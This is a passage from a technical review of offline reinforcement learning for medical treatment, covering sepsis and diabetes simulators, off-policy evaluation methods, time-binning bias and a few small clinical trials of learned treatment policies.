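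The simulator generates fictional diseases from a random number, and Hargrave and colleagues used eight of them. For each disease, they simulated a clinical trial with 131,072 patients, in which a program assigned treatments at random but favoured those with better expected results. They then trained four copies of each learning method per disease and tested each copy on 1,000 new patients.

CQL did best overall. CQL, IQL, and DQN all earned more reward than a simulated doctor, and TD3-BC did so by a smaller margin. DQN, a standard method with no safeguard for offline data, earned more reward than IQL but caused more adverse events. Hargrave and colleagues found this only because they counted adverse events separately from reward.

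*Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the standard settings, a cure adds 64 points, an adverse event subtracts 64, and each treatment subtracts between 1 and 4. Treatment penalties aside, a program that maximises this reward will therefore accept an extra adverse event in exchange for anything more than one extra cure.

The trial data are much better than the data most hospitals have. Random assignment prevents confounding by indication, and the trial data cover 131,072 patients, nearly eight times the number of sepsis patients whose records were used to build ICU-Sepsis. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that the learners' advantage over the simulated doctor doesn't seem to extend to the smaller datasets typical of health care.

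The simulated doctor can also generate records, as in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025). This doctor doesn't know the hidden disease and never gives a treatment that would worsen a symptom already above a certain level. Like real records, these leave out some dangerous combinations of patient and treatment because the doctor avoids them. A researcher could train a program on these records and measure how often it chooses a missing combination. The simulator can still compute that combination's true effects.

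### HIV drugs and DTR-Bench

Several research groups have tested learning methods on a set of equations for HIV infection. The usual version tracks six quantities: the numbers of healthy and infected cells of two types, the amount of virus, and the strength of the immune response. Every five simulated days, the learning program decides whether to give each of two types of drug, so it has four choices. Its reward rises with the strength of the immune response and falls with the amount of virus and with each drug it gives.

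The model suits research on planning, because stopping the drugs at the right moments can train the immune system to control the virus. It is a poor test of safety, because the patient can't die and side effects appear only as a fixed penalty in the reward. Nothing in the model provides a medical reason to forbid a treatment. It also has no standard set of patient records, and each research group generates its own.

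*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) brings together four simulators, for chemotherapy, radiotherapy, diabetes and sepsis. It mainly tests how well learning methods handle noisy measurements, missing data and differences between patients. These conditions reduced performance to varying degrees, and some methods never settled on a policy. The simulators allow harmful doses, but the benchmark doesn't include offline learning or a separate measure of safety over the whole course of treatment.

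### MedGym

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, used hospital records to fit a separate model to each of 770 sepsis patients. Each model combines equations, with coefficients for that patient, and a neural network that corrects for what the equations miss. The program receives the patient's bilirubin, consciousness, urine output, two measures of blood oxygen, and lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. It controls the oxygen supply, vasopressor dose and fluid rate on continuous scales.

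Time is continuous too. The program makes up to 20 decisions over 96 hours, either every 4.8 hours or at intervals it chooses, between half an hour and 36 hours. The reward is based on the SOFA score, which adds up the failure of different organs (lower is better), and includes a penalty for vasopressor use. The benchmark reports safety separately, mainly as the time lactate stays below 4 mmol/L.

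This separation makes a clear difference in one comparison. Under policies trained on a patient's own model with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, SOFA scores averaged 5.75 and lactate was over the limit for 8.6 of the 96 hours. Under a version of PPO with a soft limit on violations, SOFA scores averaged 5.74, but lactate was over the limit for only 2.2 hours. Results varied widely between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once. Policies trained on many patients together showed no consistent benefit from soft limits.

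For offline learning, the records come from a program that had already learned by trial and error on each patient's model, again with a soft limit on violations. The researchers ran it five times per patient and added a little noise to the doses. In its own tests on ten patients, this program never exceeded the lactate limit, so its records probably contain few violations or none. Policies that learned from each patient's records did as follows:

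| Policy | Final SOFA score | Time over the lactate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Program that produced the records | 5.2 | 0% |
| DQN | 7.8 | 16.3% |
| CQL | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| CQL with a guard | 5.8 | 0.1% |

The guard is an extra penalty for combinations of patient state and dose that are far from the centre of the data. DQN, which has no such penalty, caused many violations even though the records it learned from contained hardly any. This kind of failure is to be expected when doctors have always avoided a danger. With only ten patients, a few bad cases could account for most of DQN's 16.3%.

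The individual policies are a best case, because a hospital couldn't fit a model to the full course of a new patient's illness before treating the patient. The guarded policy trained on all the other patients exceeded the lactate limit 10.4% of the time.

The sepsis equations also leave out some of the most important dangers. In them, more fluid raises blood oxygen and urine output and lowers lactate, with no drawback at any dose, but excess fluid can harm real patients. The vasopressor raises lactate and reduces urine output in the equations. Doctors give it to raise blood pressure, which the model doesn't include. Under these equations, the best treatment would therefore be as much fluid and oxygen as possible and no vasopressor.

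The neural network may correct some of this, but it learns from one patient's record, which shows only the treatments that patient received. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such records can't confirm how a patient would have responded to other treatments, and they advise against using the benchmark to predict real treatment effects.

The second version, for dangerously low blood pressure, is a better test of overdoses because it includes blood pressure, and too much fluid worsens oxygen levels and urine output. The reward is highest when mean blood pressure is between 65 and 80 mmHg, but the published safety figure counts only the time above 65. A patient whose pressure reaches 130 because of a vasopressor overdose therefore counts as safe throughout, although the training penalises such high pressure.

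### Counting treatments instead of outcomes

Even with a simulator that has realistic dangers, researchers can miss a rare mistake if they look only at patients' outcomes. Suppose a policy in EpiCare gives a dangerous treatment to 1 in 1,000 patients, and it causes an adverse event in half of them. Hargrave and colleagues tested each method on 32,000 patients, so the mistake would cause about 16 additional events. If 10% of patients had an adverse event anyway, the total would be about 3,200 and would vary by about 54 from chance alone, which would hide the additional 16. Researchers who counted treatments instead would find 32 uses of the dangerous one, compared with none for a policy that had ruled it out.

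Counting dangerous doses in test runs can also miss a risk that matters when decisions are frequent. An insulin pump that decides every three minutes makes about 175,000 decisions a year. If each decision had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous dose, about 16% of patients would receive at least one in a year. Emerson and colleagues' 270 test runs contain about 1.3 million decisions per method, so a method with this risk would have about a 27% chance of producing no dangerous doses in them.

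If a policy's formula is known, a program can calculate the probability of a dose above the limit in every state that the simulated patients reach, without waiting for the policy to choose such a dose. The policy rules out those doses only where this probability is exactly zero. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of dangerous doses, even if none occurred in the test. The simulator is still needed to find out which states patients reach and which doses are dangerous there.

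### Which simulators could test a sparse policy?

The table applies the four questions to each simulator:

| Simulator | Truly dangerous treatment? | Harm scored separately? | Realistic records? | Can it separate "never" from "rarely"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova | yes, insulin overdose | yes | fairly, for a pump | yes, if researchers check the doses |
| HIV model | no | no | no standard records | no danger to count |
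| Gumbel-max sepsis | yes, some choices raise the risk of death | no, death is part of the reward | partly, since the physician's errors are random | yes, by exact calculation |
| ICU-Sepsis | no | no | partly, based on real clinicians' choices | only for rarely logged actions |
| EpiCare | yes | yes | trial data or a simulated doctor's | yes, if researchers count treatments |
| DTR-Bench | yes, for some diseases | no | no offline records | yes, if researchers check the doses |
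| MedGym, sepsis | only some | yes | no, a trained program made them | only after someone defines the dangerous doses |

None of the studies described here tested sparsemax or a bounded q-Gaussian on these simulators. The masked policies on ICU-Sepsis come closest, since they also give some actions a probability of exactly zero. But the masks exclude actions based on how often they were used in the past, and the simulator contains no dangerous treatment to avoid. TD3-BC gives zero probability to every insulin dose except the one it picks, but that dose isn't guaranteed to be safe, and Emerson and colleagues say they can't guarantee what the program will do in a given situation.

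UVA/Padova is best for testing policies that choose continuous doses, and EpiCare is best for testing policies that choose from a list of separate treatments. In both, researchers could remove the dangerous choices from the training records, train a sparse policy and a full-support policy on the rest, and measure how much probability each policy gives to the removed choices. In UVA/Padova, they would first have to work out which doses are dangerous for each virtual patient, given the food and insulin already in the body.

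## Can records show that a policy is safe before it is used?

A simulator contains only the dangers that its builders put in. To find out how its patients would fare under a new policy, a hospital has to estimate this from its records, even though the doctors in those records followed a different policy. Researchers call this **off-policy evaluation**. As with learning from records, the difficulty is that nobody observed what would have happened to patients under treatments the doctors didn't give. Probabilities of exactly zero help with part of this problem, but they also reduce the number of patients whose records can be used.

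### Reweighting past patients

**Importance weighting** counts some past patients more heavily than others, so that the group as a whole looks as if it had followed the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues explain the method with sepsis records. A patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_D(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π is the new policy and π_D is the behaviour policy. If the new policy would choose a treatment twice as often as the doctors did, a patient who received it gets double weight for that decision. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of each patient's weight times their outcome.

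The earlier sepsis example, with a single decision and 803 patients, shows what an exact zero does. The table compares the sparsemax and softmax policies with α = 0.1:

| Treatment | Doctors | Sparsemax | Weight | Softmax | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.3% | 70% | 1.12 | 57.8% | 0.93 |
| B | 37.4% | 30% | 0.80 | 38.7% | 1.04 |
| C | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 3.5% | 9.4 |

Estimated and true survival are both 76.8% for sparsemax. For softmax, estimated survival is 77.2%, but true survival is 75.5%. In the softmax estimate, the three lucky patients who survived treatment C each count 9.4 times, so the evaluation ranks the worse policy first. Sparsemax never uses C, so its estimate doesn't depend on those three patients.

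Suppose that a policy gives 5% of its probability to treatment E, which no doctor ever used, so the records give no evidence of how patients would do on it. The plain average in effect counts that 5% of patients as deaths, because it adds no survivors for them. A common variant divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which assumes that they would do as well as everyone else.

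Off-policy evaluation therefore needs **coverage**. The new policy may take an action in a state only if the data contain that action there:

if π(a|s) > 0, then π_D(a|s) > 0

In every state the new policy can reach, doctors must sometimes have chosen each action that the policy might choose. If doctors never give more than 6 units of a drug, a Gaussian policy fails this condition, called coverage, because it gives every dose some probability. A policy whose probability density is a parabola from 3 to 6 units meets it, provided that doctors used the whole of that range. Coverage is necessary but doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. For treatment C, the records of three patients are enough for coverage but still give the wrong answer.

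### The patients that exact zeros discard

If a patient received an excluded treatment even once, one factor in the record's weight is zero, which makes the whole product zero, and the evaluation discards the entire record, including the outcome. Suppose the new policy permits what the doctor did in 80% of decisions. Then only 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, of records with 18 decisions remain, which is about 69 out of 3,855 patients. With survival near 78%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, even if all 69 counted equally.

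Real policies can match very few patient records. Gottesman and colleagues held back 3,855 sepsis patients for testing and evaluated a learned policy that always gave one treatment in each state. On average, only 25 patients had a record that matched it throughout. Even the policy closest to the doctors' own practice, which always gives the treatment that doctors most often chose in each state, matched only 167.

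The 25 remaining patients also had unusually few decisions, an average of 3.7 each compared with 13 for all patients. If each decision has an 80% chance of matching, a record with four decisions has a 41% chance of remaining, so short stays are kept far more often than long ones. The weights should correct for this, but they can't make up for a lack of long records that match.

In one test, the policy that scored best never gave fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who received neither treatment counted towards its score, and most of them had been in little danger. Correcting for this would have required records of very sick patients whom doctors left untreated, and there were almost none.

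When a policy permits more treatments, more patients' records can be used to evaluate it. If it permits the doctor's choice 95% of the time, about 40% of 18-step records remain usable. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that can choose more than one treatment partly for this reason. They also recommend staying close to what doctors do, which means that records can best test the policies that would change treatment the least.

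Replacing the zeros with small probabilities keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. Statisticians measure how much information the weighted records provide with the **effective sample size**, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If 99 patients have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 1.2. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports effective sample sizes for policies evaluated on 500 test patients. A policy that chose treatments at random had an effective sample size of 1.0, even though it gave every treatment some probability. One of the learned policies also had an effective sample size of 1.0, because a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500.

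The effective sample can be small even when each patient's record is short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions each about drugs that prevent blood clots. The effective sample was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Doctors had given the most common of the six treatment options about 35 times as often as the rarest.

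Some researchers avoid weights and plot how many patients died against the gap between the doctor's dose and the policy's recommendation. They count it in the policy's favor if deaths are lowest where the two agree, but Gottesman and colleagues got that result for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. Most doses are small and the sickest patients receive the largest ones, so a large gap mostly identifies very sick patients, whatever the policy recommends.

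### Predicting outcomes instead

**Fitted Q-evaluation** doesn't need whole records that match. It uses the Bellman equation to estimate the value of one fixed policy. The program starts with a rough guess for Q and calculates a target for every logged decision:

target = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

The method retrains Q to predict the targets, recalculates the targets with the retrained Q, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing much. The policy's score is the average value of the treatments it would choose for patients at the start of their records.

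The sum weights each possible next treatment by the new policy's probability of choosing it, so a treatment with zero probability adds nothing. An inflated estimate for C therefore can't raise the score of a policy that never uses C. If a patient received C at one of 18 decisions, the other 17 still contribute to the estimate, whereas importance weighting would discard all 18.

But fitted Q-evaluation also needs coverage, and it gives less warning when coverage is missing. It would score a policy that always chose C at 100% survival instead of 50%. A neural network still produces a value for a dose that no doctor ever gave. With importance weighting, a tiny effective sample would reveal the problem.

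The overestimates can be impossibly high. Gottesman and colleagues fitted a model to sepsis patients' records and used it to predict the value of their learned policy. The model predicted about 70 on the usual scale from −100 to +100, but saving every patient would have scored only about 50, because later rewards counted for less.

Reusing the Q-values from training as the policy's score is an even weaker method, because those values tend to be too high. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the estimated improvement was 5 to 131 times as large with this method as with fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites an earlier comparison in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, while the correlation for Q-values from training stayed below 0.3.

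### When severity looks like a treatment effect

The ratio of 5 to 131 compares two estimates, and even the better one can be wrong. In Rhee's main example, the reward was based on a disability score from 0 to 6, measured three months after the stroke. Under fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy at first appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first days, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Even the larger advantage corresponds to only about 0.06 points on the disability scale.

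Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information collected before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.13). After a similar correction for early deterioration, it was 0.0025 (p = 0.29). With disability measured after a year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero. Rhee concludes that the original reward largely measured how ill patients were at the start, and that this wrongly appeared in the evaluation as a benefit of treatment.

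The arithmetic suggests a slightly different explanation. A prediction made before treatment doesn't depend on which policy the patient then follows, so subtracting it lowers every policy's value by the same amount and should leave the difference between two policies unchanged. The difference could have shrunk because fitted Q-evaluation hadn't fully adjusted for the patients' initial condition, which would be ordinary confounding. The corrected reward also left out a separate penalty for death, which could explain part of the change. In either case, the reported advantage was too fragile to justify using the policy.

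A standard check, the E-value, did not reveal the problem. It estimates how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee reported an E-value of 18.37 for the larger advantage, which would normally mean a very robust finding. But Rhee calculated it from the advantage divided by its standard error, so even a tiny effect gets a high E-value if it is estimated precisely.

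Another check is whether the weights make patients who received different treatments similar in age, blood pressure and other recorded features. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied such checks to offline studies of treatment. They conclude that nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust, because either the studies run a high risk of bias or the checks are inadequate for decisions over many steps.

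Fitted Q-evaluation can also give a good score to a policy that copies harmful patterns. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that the method can't detect such "toxic mimicry". Suppose some patients in the records were in comfort care. A program trained without this information may learn to withdraw treatment from similar patients who could recover. If nearly all such patients in the records died, the records give the evaluation little evidence that treatment would have saved them.

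### A range instead of a single score

One response to missing data is to report how much the gaps could change the results. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, published in November 2026, does this for the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. By default, ICU-Sepsis gives rarely logged actions the average effect of the well-documented actions in the same state. It also offers a harsher rule, under which every rarely logged action kills the patient.

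The choice between these rules can greatly change the result. A policy that picks treatments at random saves 78.0% of patients under the averaging rule but 0.8% under the death rule. The clinicians' policy saves 78.2% under the averaging rule and 41.6% under the death rule. BCQ with a mask, which never takes a rarely logged action, saves 80.3% under both.

The study uses the two rules to set the ends of a range. The death rule gives a lower bound whatever the missing treatments do, because no outcome is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if rarely logged actions have **no hidden benefit**, meaning they are no better than the average of the well-documented ones. The records can't confirm this assumption.

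The width of the range has a simple limit:

width ≤ p × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the chance that the policy takes at least one rarely logged action during a stay. To see why, imagine the same patient in two versions of the simulator that differ only in how they fill the gaps. Nothing differs until the policy first takes a rarely logged action. At most a share p of patients reach that point, and the most that can change for each of them is survival instead of death. Adding p to the lower bound therefore gives an upper bound that holds without any assumption:

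| Policy | Stays with a rarely logged action | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ with a mask | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ without a mask | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| IQL, unrestricted | 1.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

A sparse policy that permits only well-documented treatments has a single value instead of a range, because p is zero. If p is small, the range is narrow. For example, a policy with a 0.1% chance of taking a rarely logged action at each of 18 decisions has a range at most 1.8 percentage points wide.

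The clinicians' row shows that they take at least one rarely logged action in about 48% of simulated stays, and that such actions make up 12% of all their decisions. Each is rare in its own state, but together they are a large part of ordinary practice. A policy that banned them all would depart from what doctors did for almost half of the patients. It would also be hard to evaluate by importance weighting, which would discard those patients.

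The death rule is too pessimistic about these rare treatments. If every patient who received one had died, at most about 52% of the clinicians' patients could have survived, but 77% did. The records therefore give some information about how patients fared after rare treatments as a group, which the range doesn't take into account, but they don't show which of those treatments were harmful.

### Which comparisons does the range settle?

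The study counts one policy as certified to beat another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The researchers ran 20 learning methods on 50 sets of simulated records and compared the resulting policies in pairs. One policy was certified to beat the other in 72.9% of pairs if rarely logged actions were assumed to have no hidden benefit, and in 53.5% without that assumption. In almost all of these certified pairs, neither policy ever took a rarely logged action, so the filled-in effects made no difference.

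Among the pairs where at least one policy took such actions, only 6.6% were certified without the assumption, compared with 46.3% with it. These percentages depend on which methods the researchers compared, but they show how much invented data can affect a ranking on this benchmark.

The extra comparisons were also fragile. For half of them, a hidden benefit of 9% of the largest amount possible was enough to overturn the result. For example, if there is no hidden benefit, survival is 80.3% under BCQ with a mask and at most 80.2% under BCQ without one. The mask's advantage is no longer certain if the rare treatments could raise survival without the mask by as little as 0.2 percentage points.

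The averaging rule ranks BCQ without a mask third among 19 policies, but the range doesn't certify that it beats any of the other 18. Without the assumption, no policy is certified to beat the clinicians, or even random choice. The well-documented actions alone can't rule out that choosing at random is good medicine, but this result doesn't suggest that it is.

### How often were the certified results right?

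Nobody knows the true effects of the missing treatments in ICU-Sepsis, so the researchers tested their method on simulators where the true effects are known. They built a similar benchmark from the Gumbel-max sepsis simulator and compared the certified rankings with the true ones.

In the first test, the benchmark received the exact effects of the well-documented actions, and none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. Of these, 110,330 were mathematically guaranteed to be correct, and the other 41,907 relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit. The simulator suits this assumption because its rarely logged actions are mostly harmful.

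The random Garnet problems include a harder case, in which rarely logged actions often cure the patient. In that case, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong. The sensitivity analysis identified most of the wrong ones. Among comparisons that could withstand a hidden benefit more than half the largest possible size, only 3% were wrong.

A real benchmark also has to estimate the effects of well-documented actions. When the researchers did this, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong on the sepsis simulator and 9.2% on the Garnet problems. On the sepsis simulator, the error rate was 14.4% for pairs of policies that never took a rarely logged action and 2.7% for other pairs. Staying within well-documented actions removes the doubt about invented effects, but estimates for common treatments can still be wrong. In one setting with 2,000 hospital stays, five methods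 seemed to beat IQL in 89 certified comparisons, and all 89 were wrong.

Hiding relevant information did more damage. Removing diabetes from the patient's state, while the simulated physician could still see it, raised the share of certified comparisons that were wrong from 7.5% to 43.7%. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients into simplified states, but no one can measure how much this distorts its rankings.

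The range can be widened to include the uncertainty in the estimates. With strict 95% confidence limits and 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays, the ranges always contained the true value, but they spanned at least 94% of all possible values, which was too wide to settle any comparison. A looser method, which repeatedly resampled the stays, reduced the errors from 11.0% to 2.4% in the settings where it was tested. It certified about half of the pairs, but it has no guarantee.

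### What happens inside a four-hour block

Records can also lose the order of events when studies group them into four-hour blocks, as most sepsis studies do. Frost and colleagues cite earlier research on a flaw in how some studies do this, which Emory University publicised in June 2026. If a program averages blood pressure over the same four hours in which it totals the vasopressor dose, the average includes readings taken after the drug began to work. A patient whose pressure was dangerously low when the doctor gave the drug at noon, but normal from one o'clock, then appears to have had nearly normal pressure when treated. This is called look-ahead bias, because the patient's state includes information the doctor didn't yet have.

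The recommended remedy is to use the readings from the previous block. But this reverses cause and effect, as Frost and colleagues found in insulin records. The typical delay between a high glucose reading and the resulting increase in the insulin rate was 14 minutes, and for low readings it was 8 minutes, so the reading and the rate change usually fall in the same block. Averaging can also hide a dangerous reading. For example, readings of 50 and 150 mg/dL average 100, which looks healthy.

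To find out whether this matters, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with the 30 virtual diabetes patients of the UVA/Padova simulator. They used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A program standing in for a clinician changed the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers prepared its records in four ways: unprocessed, split into ten-minute steps, averaged over two-hour blocks, and averaged over four-hour blocks. They trained behavioural cloning, IQL and CQL on each version, 50 times each.

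IQL and CQL did much better than the program that had produced the data when they were trained on unprocessed records. When trained on four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than that program, and up to 60% worse than they did with unprocessed records. Two-hour blocks gave results in between.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal this. On unprocessed records, its predictions for IQL and CQL were close to what the policies achieved. On records in blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so actions that looked good because of the distortion also scored well, and a hospital with only such records would see no sign of the problem.

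The results for behavioural cloning also show that limiting doses does not guarantee safety. All the policies used a Beta distribution, which confined the insulin rate to the same range, 0 to 0.5 units a minute, for every patient and glucose level. Yet when cloning learned from records in blocks, nearly every run ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

The size of the loss may be different in hospitals. The simulated clinician made a decision about every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour block usually combined several decisions. Real doctors also tend to act sooner when a patient deteriorates, whereas the simulated intervals were random. Frost and colleagues tested every policy either at ten-minute steps or at the random intervals, and never tested a policy trained on four-hour blocks at four-hour intervals. Part of such a policy's loss may therefore come from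 being used at intervals it wasn't trained on.

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records, and they too had to judge performance from records. The results varied with how they set up the learning, but steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable performance overall.

Frost and colleagues suggest keeping the natural intervals between decisions and discounting later rewards by the time elapsed. Both this approach and shorter steps would preserve more of what happened, but shorter steps make importance weighting harder. A 72-hour record contains 18 decisions at four-hour steps or 72 at hourly steps. With hourly steps, keeping the same 1.8% of patients would require the new policy to permit the doctor's choice about 94.6% of the time instead of 80%.

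## What has been shown with real patients?

Very few of these policies have been used to treat patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care. Three tested the learned policy in a trial with people, two used simulated patients, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. The list isn't complete (it leaves out Emerson and colleagues' insulin-pump study, for example), but a few missing studies wouldn't change these proportions much.

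Most of the evidence also comes from a single hospital in Boston. In their table, 36 of the 50 studies used some version of MIMIC, a database of that hospital's patients. Fourteen studies have sepsis or septic shock in their titles, and none of them included a trial.

The three trials covered other conditions. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that recommends insulin doses. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a program controlled electrical stimulation of the brain. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that sets exercises for men who leak urine after prostate surgery.

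| | Insulin | Brain stimulation | Bladder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Time under the program | up to 5 days each | about 15 hours in total | 3 months each |
| Compared with | the same patients on the first day | the same patients under constant stimulation | the same patients beforehand |
| Main result | mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | 20–55% less energy, mostly similar symptoms | median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |
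| Adverse events | no severe low glucose | no count in the main text | no count in the abstract |

Together the trials treated 36 people, and none had a separate control group.

### Insulin for hospital patients

Wang and colleagues trained their program on the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes at two Shanghai hospitals. One part, the patient model, predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a series of doses. The other part proposes doses for the next day, tests them on the patient model, and recommends the plan with the best predicted result.

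The researchers first compared the program's advice with doctors' advice. An expert panel set reference doses for 40 patients. The program's doses differed from these by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. At another hospital, experts who didn't know which plan was which preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Expert approval of the doses is weaker evidence than how patients fare on them.

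In the trial, a doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL (a drop of 2.5 mmol/L) between the first and last 24 hours. Time in the healthy range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below it stayed at just over 1%, or less than 20 minutes a day.

Ordinary care might have done just as well. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L once doctors had adjusted the insulin. Glucose fell by exactly that amount when the program chose the doses. Patients also ate standard hospital meals, which could have lowered their glucose whoever chose the doses.

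The safety result is encouraging but weak. None of the 16 patients had severe low glucose, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the program's recommendations, so the result also depends on their decisions to reject the rest. Judging the program alone would require knowing what the rejected doses would have done.

The program itself had only loose limits and could choose any dose from 1 to 40 units. Forty units can be an ordinary daily dose of long-acting insulin, but that much fast-acting insulin could be fatal. If each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, as in the earlier example, 40 units would lower it by 800 mg/dL. The printed range also leaves out zero, so the program couldn't recommend skipping an injection for a patient whose glucose was already low.

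During training, a penalty pulled the doses towards the ones doctors had given. Wang and colleagues write that this "ensures" clinically feasible doses, but a penalty can only make unusual doses less likely. The patient model's glucose predictions were also wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average, so a plan predicted to bring a patient to a healthy 5.5 could easily take them below 3.9, where low glucose begins. Choosing the plan with the best prediction also favours plans whose predictions are too optimistic, just as a learner favours treatment C in the sepsis example.

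### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease can have electrodes implanted in the brain areas that control movement. The devices approved at the time of Gao and colleagues' trial delivered pulses at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause involuntary movements or slurred speech. The researchers wanted to use less stimulation without letting the symptoms return.

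Their program sets the strength every two seconds based on a brain signal called the beta amplitude, which tends to rise when the disease is poorly controlled. The reward falls by 1 when the signal is above a threshold, and by up to 0.3 depending on the strength used. Halving the strength from its maximum reduces the second penalty by 0.15, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance that the signal is above the threshold increases by less than 15 percentage points.

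The program can choose any stimulation strength from zero up to a hard limit, which is the level clinicians had already set for that patient. The patient has already lived with that highest strength, so the main remaining danger is too little stimulation. However, the range doesn't limit how abruptly the strength may change.

The trial took place during monthly clinic visits. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, with a session of constant stimulation between any two sessions under the program. Energy use fell significantly in all four patients. On the other measures (the beta signal, hand speed, tremor and the patients' own ratings), most comparisons showed no significant difference.

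Gao and colleagues conclude that the program works as well as constant stimulation, but their trial was too small to establish that. One patient spent 97 minutes under the full program, over somewhere between 5 and 19 sessions, and a moderate loss of benefit could easily go unnoticed in so few. The researchers would probably have noticed a large loss, because most measures differed significantly when they switched the stimulation off.

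The data for this "offline" method came partly from trial and error on the patients. In the early visits, a simple controller picked stimulation strengths at random between a lower limit and the clinicians' level, to show how the brain responded. This was done in a formal trial with informed consent, close supervision, an ethics board's approval and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. The random choices were defensible because clinicians already knew a safe upper limit and could restore normal stimulation within seconds. Nobody has a comparable range for vasopressors in a patient with septic shock, whose right dose may change within the hour.

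The trial also made it possible to check how well policies can be evaluated from records. Gao and colleagues trained a simulator of each patient, used it to rank six policies, and compared the rankings with the results in the clinic. The simulator's rankings generally matched those results better than rankings from importance weighting did. Ranking six similar policies in short, supervised sessions is easier than evaluating a new sepsis treatment, but few other studies have real outcomes to check against.

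### Exercises after prostate surgery

Fan and colleagues' app recommends pelvic-floor exercises, drinking times and intervals between toilet visits. They built it from the bladder diaries of 150 men and tested it on 16 others. Over three months, the median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams.

Many of these men would have improved anyway. All 16 had had surgery within the previous six months, and this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months. Fan and colleagues call the results exploratory and draw no conclusion about whether the app works.

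The app earns points when a man completes his exercises and keeps using it, and loses points for abrupt changes to the plan. The researchers deliberately left leaks out of the reward because leaks respond slowly and vary a lot from person to person. A plan could therefore score well without improving the incontinence.

Its protections are the most varied of the three. The app chooses from a fixed list of changes, such as 15 more minutes of exercise, and each has to stay within a preset range. Clinicians can add rules for a particular patient, including contraindications. If the program is unsure, or the patient's condition is complicated, a clinician reviews the advice. These precautions are sensible, but a bad recommendation usually does little harm, such as causing sore muscles or an inconvenient drinking schedule.

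### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy in this field, the AI Clinician for sepsis, has never had a trial of this kind. Komorowski and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018, reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it would have recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found that this comparison can favour even a policy that never treats anybody.

Other criticism concerned the data. Frost and colleagues cite a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues of averaging over four-hour blocks, yet they list 12 sepsis studies that use such blocks.

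Festor and colleagues (2022), who included some of the original team, later examined the AI Clinician's safety. They worked with clinical experts to define four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis care, then counted how often the program and the doctors made each kind in past records. The program made fewer than the doctors in three categories, with no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous decisions and trained a new version, which made fewer still.

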